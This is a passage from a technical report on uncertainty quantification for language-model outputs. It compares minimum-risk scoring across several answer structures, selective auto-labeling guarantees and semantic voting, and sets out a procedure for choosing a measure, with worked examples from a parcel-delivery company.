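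The choice of distance also affects the answer. Squaring the number of days penalizes large errors more heavily. The best answer for the second set of samples is then their mean, about 21 May, which none of the samples gave. Tomov and colleagues cite Lukasik and colleagues (2024), who found that choosing numerical answers in this way, with absolute or squared errors, worked better than taking the most probable text.

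Tomov and colleagues tested five other structures. In the table, p is the share of samples that contain an item or relation.

| Structure | Distance | Best answer | Lowest risk | Task in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 if the same, 1 if different | Most common label | 1 − vote share | Trivia |
| Set | Number of items in only one of the two sets | Items in at least half the samples | Sum of the smaller of p and 1 − p for each item | Questions with several answers |
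| Graph | Number of relations in only one of the two graphs | Relations in at least half the samples | The same sum over relations | News summaries |
| Embedding | 1 − cosine similarity | Average vector, rescaled to length 1 | 1 − length of the average vector | Translation |
| Probability distribution | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Average distribution | Entropy of the average − average entropy | Questions with several answers |

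When the outputs are labels, a sample adds 0 to the sum if it matches the answer and 1 if it doesn't. The risk of an answer is then one minus the share of samples that match it, so the most common answer has the lowest risk. Vote share therefore measures uncertainty correctly if all mistakes are equally bad.

The company may consider some mistakes worse than others. The earlier message about a torn box had probabilities of 0.60 for "lost", 0.25 for "damaged", 0.10 for "late" and 0.05 for "other". If labeling a damaged parcel "lost" is five times as bad as any other mistake, the risk of answering "lost" is 5 × 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.40. The risk of answering "damaged" is 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.75, so "damaged" is the better answer even though "lost" is more probable.

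A graph records the relations in a text, such as "Paris is the capital of France". The method keeps every relation that appears in at least half the samples, which resembles scoring claims by how many samples support them. Identical translations have embeddings whose average has length 1, and their risk is 0, while two translations with embeddings at right angles have an average of length 0.71 and a risk of 0.29.

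The probability distribution is meant for questions with more than one valid answer. The program prompts the model to list the possible answers with a probability for each. Suppose the question is which ocean borders the USA, and every sample gives the Pacific and the Atlantic 50% each. The average distribution and each sample have the same entropy, 0.69, so the risk is 0. If half the samples give the Pacific 100% and the other half give the Atlantic 100%, the average distribution is the same but the risk is 0.69. The score separates a model that consistently reports two possible answers from one whose answer changes between samples. It still depends on the probabilities the model states, so a model that states the same wrong ones every time also gets a risk of 0.

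### Two sets of samples with the same vote share

Suppose a customer's message says which items were missing from a parcel, and the model extracts the list five times. With the items labelled a to j, two of the samples are {a, b, c, d}, and the other three differ.

| Other three samples | 1 − vote share | Best answer | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} | 0.6 | {a, b, c, d} | 0.6 |
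| {e, f}, {g, h}, {i, j} | 0.6 | Empty set | 2.8 |

In the first row, item a is in every sample, and b, c and d are each in four out of five. All four items belong in the best answer, and the risk is 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The samples are on average 0.6 items away from this answer.

In the second row, a, b, c and d each appear in two of the five samples, and the other six items each appear in one. Every item appears in fewer than half the samples, so the best answer is the empty set. Its risk is 4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.8. The most common list, {a, b, c, d}, has a higher risk of 3.6, because it differs from each of the other three lists by six items.

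The vote share is the same in both rows because it treats any two different lists as completely different. Entropy over whole lists has the same problem and is 1.33 in both rows. It would be strange to send a customer the empty set, but the company can treat it as a decision to abstain and have someone read the message.

### What a high risk guarantees

The lowest risk is, by definition, no higher than the risk of any other answer, including the correct one. If ℓ* is the correct answer, then

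lowest risk ≤ risk(ℓ*) = average distance from the samples to the correct answer

This gives a lower bound on the samples' average error without any ground-truth labels. In the second row, the samples must be at least 2.8 items away from the correct list on average, whatever that list is. When the outputs are labels and the most common one has a vote share of 0.4, the bound means that at most 40% of the samples can be right.

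A low risk guarantees nothing. If the model makes a self-consistent error, its risk is 0, however far the answer is from the truth.

A high risk also doesn't prove that the answer shown to the user is wrong, because the bound applies to the average sample. If the missing items were a, b, c and d, the most common list in the second row would be perfect, even though the samples would be 3.6 items away from the truth on average.

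The bound also assumes that there is only one correct answer. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and gives ten suitable animals equally often, the risk with the label distance is 0.9, even though every sample is right. Tomov and colleagues deal with this by treating the full set of valid answers, or a probability distribution over them, as what the model has to get right.

### How well the risk predicts quality

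Tomov and colleagues drew 20 samples per prompt from each of four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They compared the lowest risk with seven other uncertainty measures. The lowest risk had the best average rank by prediction rejection ratio (PRR) on all five structures except labels.

The next table averages results over the four models. Each figure is the chance that, when two outputs differ in quality, the one with the higher uncertainty score is worse. This extends AUROC to graded quality, so 0.5 still means random guessing. "Entropy after conversion" is the entropy of the converted answers, ignoring the distances between them. The outputs come from beam search, which explores several continuations at once and returns the most probable text it finds.

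| Structure and quality measure | Lowest risk | Entropy after conversion | Semantic entropy | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, exact match | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Sets, item distance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Graphs, AlignScore | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Embeddings, COMET | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Distributions, Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

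For trivia, the framework offers no clear gain. Its score is just one minus the vote share, and CoCoA, which also uses the answer's probability, does better.

For sets, both the risk and entropy after conversion beat semantic entropy, so most of the benefit seems to come from extracting the lists rather than from measuring how much they differ. On average PRR, using the distance appears to help more (0.78 compared with 0.71), but the paper reports identical PRRs for beam-search outputs and for the lowest-risk answers, so one of the two tables is probably wrong.

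The gain is largest for summaries. It is even larger when quality is measured by the number of matching relations, where the risk scores 0.71 and the best alternative scores 0.60. But that test uses the same distance as the risk, which gives the risk an advantage. The risk scores only 0.62 on AlignScore, a more independent test of factual support. A company that used the risk to reject summaries would still make many mistakes.

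The advantage may also be smaller for larger models. With Qwen2.5 72B, the risk had the highest PRR on sets, but not on trivia, translation or distributions. On summaries, it had the highest PRR with the two measures based on matching relations, but not with AlignScore.

The lowest-risk answers were often better than ordinary ones, especially when the samples varied widely. On questions with several answers, the distance from the correct set, divided by the size of that set, averaged 0.78 with beam search and 0.68 with the lowest-risk answers. The F1 score barely changed (0.61 to 0.62). For summaries, the average AlignScore rose from 0.84 to 0.87, but these summaries were lists of relations separated by full stops. Turning them into readable text would take another model, which could introduce new errors.

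The conversion can also go wrong. Tomov and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to extract sets of answers, and the entailment model DeBERTa to group short answers. If the extraction treats "Leeds depot" and "our Leeds warehouse" as different items, it creates disagreement that the model's answers don't contain. The researchers also chose the structure and distance for each dataset themselves, so their results don't show whether a program could choose well.

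### Fixed pairings of task and score

A simpler rule uses one score for each type of task. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to decide which model-generated labels a company can accept without human review. For classification and multiple choice, the score is one minus the probability of the most likely option. For mathematics and code, it is based on token probabilities in the least confident parts of the response.

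The paper proves that the ideal score is the probability that the answer is wrong. For classification, this would equal one minus the highest probability if the model's probabilities were exactly right, which justifies the first pairing but not the second. In an appendix, the company kept more of the right mathematics answers by using agreement among samples than by using the token-based score.

The method uses a small labeled set to turn either score into an error guarantee. Suppose the company checks 499 random outputs and finds 99 wrong. Each unchecked output gets a p-value, roughly the share of those 99 wrong outputs that had a lower uncertainty score. An output with a small p-value has a lower uncertainty score than most of the wrong outputs, so it is probably right.

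If the company wants at most 10% of the accepted outputs to be wrong, the program sorts the p-values of the 10,000 unchecked outputs from smallest to largest and finds the largest j for which

j-th p-value ≤ 0.10 × (j / 10,000) × (500 / 100)

It then accepts the first j outputs. The last factor, (499 + 1) / (99 + 1), adjusts for the share of outputs that are wrong, which is only about a fifth. Suppose the largest such j is 6,000, where the limit is 0.30. About 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, and about 30% of those have p-values below 0.30. The accepted group should therefore contain about 600 wrong outputs, which is 10% of 6,000.

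The guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, so a poor score makes the company accept fewer outputs but doesn't raise the expected error rate. Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, it holds only on average and requires the checked and unchecked outputs to come from the same mix.

The experiments show how much the score matters. On difficult mathematics questions, the same score worked much better for one model than for another. With a 5% target, the method accepted 75% of the answers from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and reduced the error rate from 8.9% to 5.0%. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it rejected nearly half the answers and reduced the error rate only from 6.0% to 4.7%.

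### Similarity instead of exact matches

Another rule is to count votes when answers can match exactly and to average their similarities when they can't. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses average similarity for translation and summarization. It samples 64 responses, converts each to a vector with a sentence encoder, and scores each by its average cosine similarity to the others.

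Semantic voting closely matches the embedding case in the table of structures, because one minus the average similarity is the average distance. The response with the highest score is therefore the sample with the lowest risk. Unlike the method of Tomov and colleagues, semantic voting can only choose one of the samples, but the result is always readable text.

Jiang and colleagues used the similarity scores to train models to prefer the highest-scoring response to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average BLEU score on translation into English from four languages rose from 15.1 to 18.4. When they reversed the preferences, nearly all the models did worse than before training, which is good evidence that the scores contain information about quality. Building the training pairs took 0.1% to 5% of the time needed by methods in which the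 model evaluates its own responses.

They didn't test semantic voting as an uncertainty score. Before voting, the program groups the responses and discards all but the largest group. This removes irrelevant responses, which helps when training weak models, but it could also hide disagreement. If 40 sampled letters offered a refund and 24 refused one, the program might discard all the refusals and report high agreement. A company that wants to measure uncertainty should keep every group.

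### Choosing where to look in the model

The methods above choose a measure by the form of the output. Liang and colleagues choose by what the measure should predict. They distinguish four points at which a program can observe uncertainty:

- the updates that each component of the model adds to its internal state
- the internal state itself, which is the sum of those updates
- the token probabilities that the model computes from that state
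- the meanings of the texts that it produces

A program can calculate each of these from the one before it, but each step loses some information. Different updates can add up to the same state, and different wordings can have the same meaning. Liang and colleagues recommend first finding the points that contain enough information to predict the target, then choosing the measure that needs the least compute among those that use one of these points.

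By this rule, a system would compare the samples' meanings when they give the same answer to an opinion question in different words, and would use the model's internal states when the samples repeat one mistake on a mathematics question. To find out whether an answer came from a supplied document or from the model's memory, a program may need the separate updates from the model's components, because the sum of the updates doesn't show what each component contributed. Checking whether the document supports the answer is easier and requires only the document and the answer.

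In a test of trained classifiers, the benefit of looking inside the model depended on the question format. For one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, classifiers that used only the meanings of answers had an AUROC of 0.922 on PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Adding token probabilities and internal states raised it to 0.965. On multiple choice, the AUROC was between 0.796 and 0.807 at all four levels of access. When the answer is a single letter, reducing it to its meaning discards no variation in wording, so a company has little reason to pay for access to internal states.

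### Can a program identify the task by itself?

A general-purpose language model receives no separate label for the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the prompt determines whether the model answers a question, translates or summarizes, and that people can phrase the same task in many ways. A system that handles arbitrary prompts would therefore have to infer the task before selecting a distance.

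A brief search found no published system that infers the task type from a prompt and then selects an uncertainty measure, though such systems may exist. Related work on improving prompts without labels also relies on rules written by people. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts by having a judge model choose between their outputs. For multiple-choice questions, the judge picks the answer it considers correct, or the better reasoning if both answers are the same. For open-ended questions, it considers accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity.

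In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) don't need to identify the task because they use the same rule for every task, asking a judge which output better meets the requirements. The two methods also search for prompts in different ways, so their results don't show whether task-specific rules help. A suitable rule can't make up for a weak judge. On one set of geometry questions, Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B was only slightly better than chance at picking the right answer when two outputs disagreed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better.

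A company could build a simple detector by asking a language model to classify each prompt, then checking the classification against the samples. If a program can convert 19 of 20 samples to dates, the question probably asks for a date. But the form of an answer doesn't always show which distance to use. Parcel numbers 48213 and 48214 differ by one but refer to different parcels, so the system should treat them as different labels, not nearby numbers. The detector therefore needs to use the prompt as well as the samples.

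### A procedure for choosing a measure

The following procedure combines published results, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It starts with the output format, which suggests how to compare answers and which score to try first.

| Output | Comparison | Score to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | Exact match | Highest option probability, or vote share |
| Number or date | Size of the difference | Average distance to the median |
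| Name or short phrase | Same meaning | Probability of the answer, or CoCoA |
| List | Items in only one of the lists | Lowest risk for sets |
| Long factual text | Claim by claim | Share of samples that support each claim |
| Translation | Similarity in meaning | CoCoA |
| Open-ended writing | No reliable distance | A judge model with the source material |

The program next needs to determine how many answers are valid. If there is only one, disagreement among the samples is a useful warning. If any of several answers will do, as in Goloburda and colleagues' example of desert animals, the program could ask for all the valid answers and compare the lists, or check the single answer against a source. If the question is ambiguous, the program should ask for clarification instead of giving a score.

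The company then has to decide how heavily to penalize a partly wrong answer. Suppose the penalty for wrongly listing a missing item is nine times the penalty for leaving one out. For an item that appears in a share p of the samples, the expected penalty is 9 × (1 − p) if the program includes it and p if it doesn't, so the program should include it only when p is at least 0.9. In the earlier example with {a, b, c} and similar lists, the best answer would shrink from four items to item a alone.

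Access to the model narrows the choice further. If a service returns only text, the program can compare samples, prompt the model to state its confidence or use a judge. If the service also returns token probabilities, the program can use the probability of the answer. With access to internal states and some labeled answers, the company can also train a classifier on those states.

If the budget allows only one output per prompt, a system can choose among token probabilities, stated confidence, internal states and a judge. With a larger budget, three to five samples are usually enough for claims. For lists, Tomov and colleagues used 20, though they found that even a few samples gave better lists than beam search. If self-consistent errors are a concern, some samples should come from another model.

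Many outputs mix several types. A letter may contain a refund amount, a date and an explanation, and the program can score the first two as numbers and the explanation as claims. It shouldn't add the results directly, because a risk of £5 and a risk of 1.2 days have different units. The company can convert both to an expected cost or set a separate threshold for each. The same applies to a batch that contains labels, lists and letters. Huang and colleagues describe a version of their method that controls the error rate within each group separately, which would suit such a batch if the company has enough labelled examples of every type.

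When the type remains unclear, the program can calculate the score for each plausible type and hold the output back if any score is high. This cautious approach will send more correct answers to staff for checking. If fewer than, say, nine in ten samples fit any structure, the program should pass the output to a person or to a judge that can read the source material. It shouldn't force the remaining samples into a structure or drop them, because they may be the ones that disagree.
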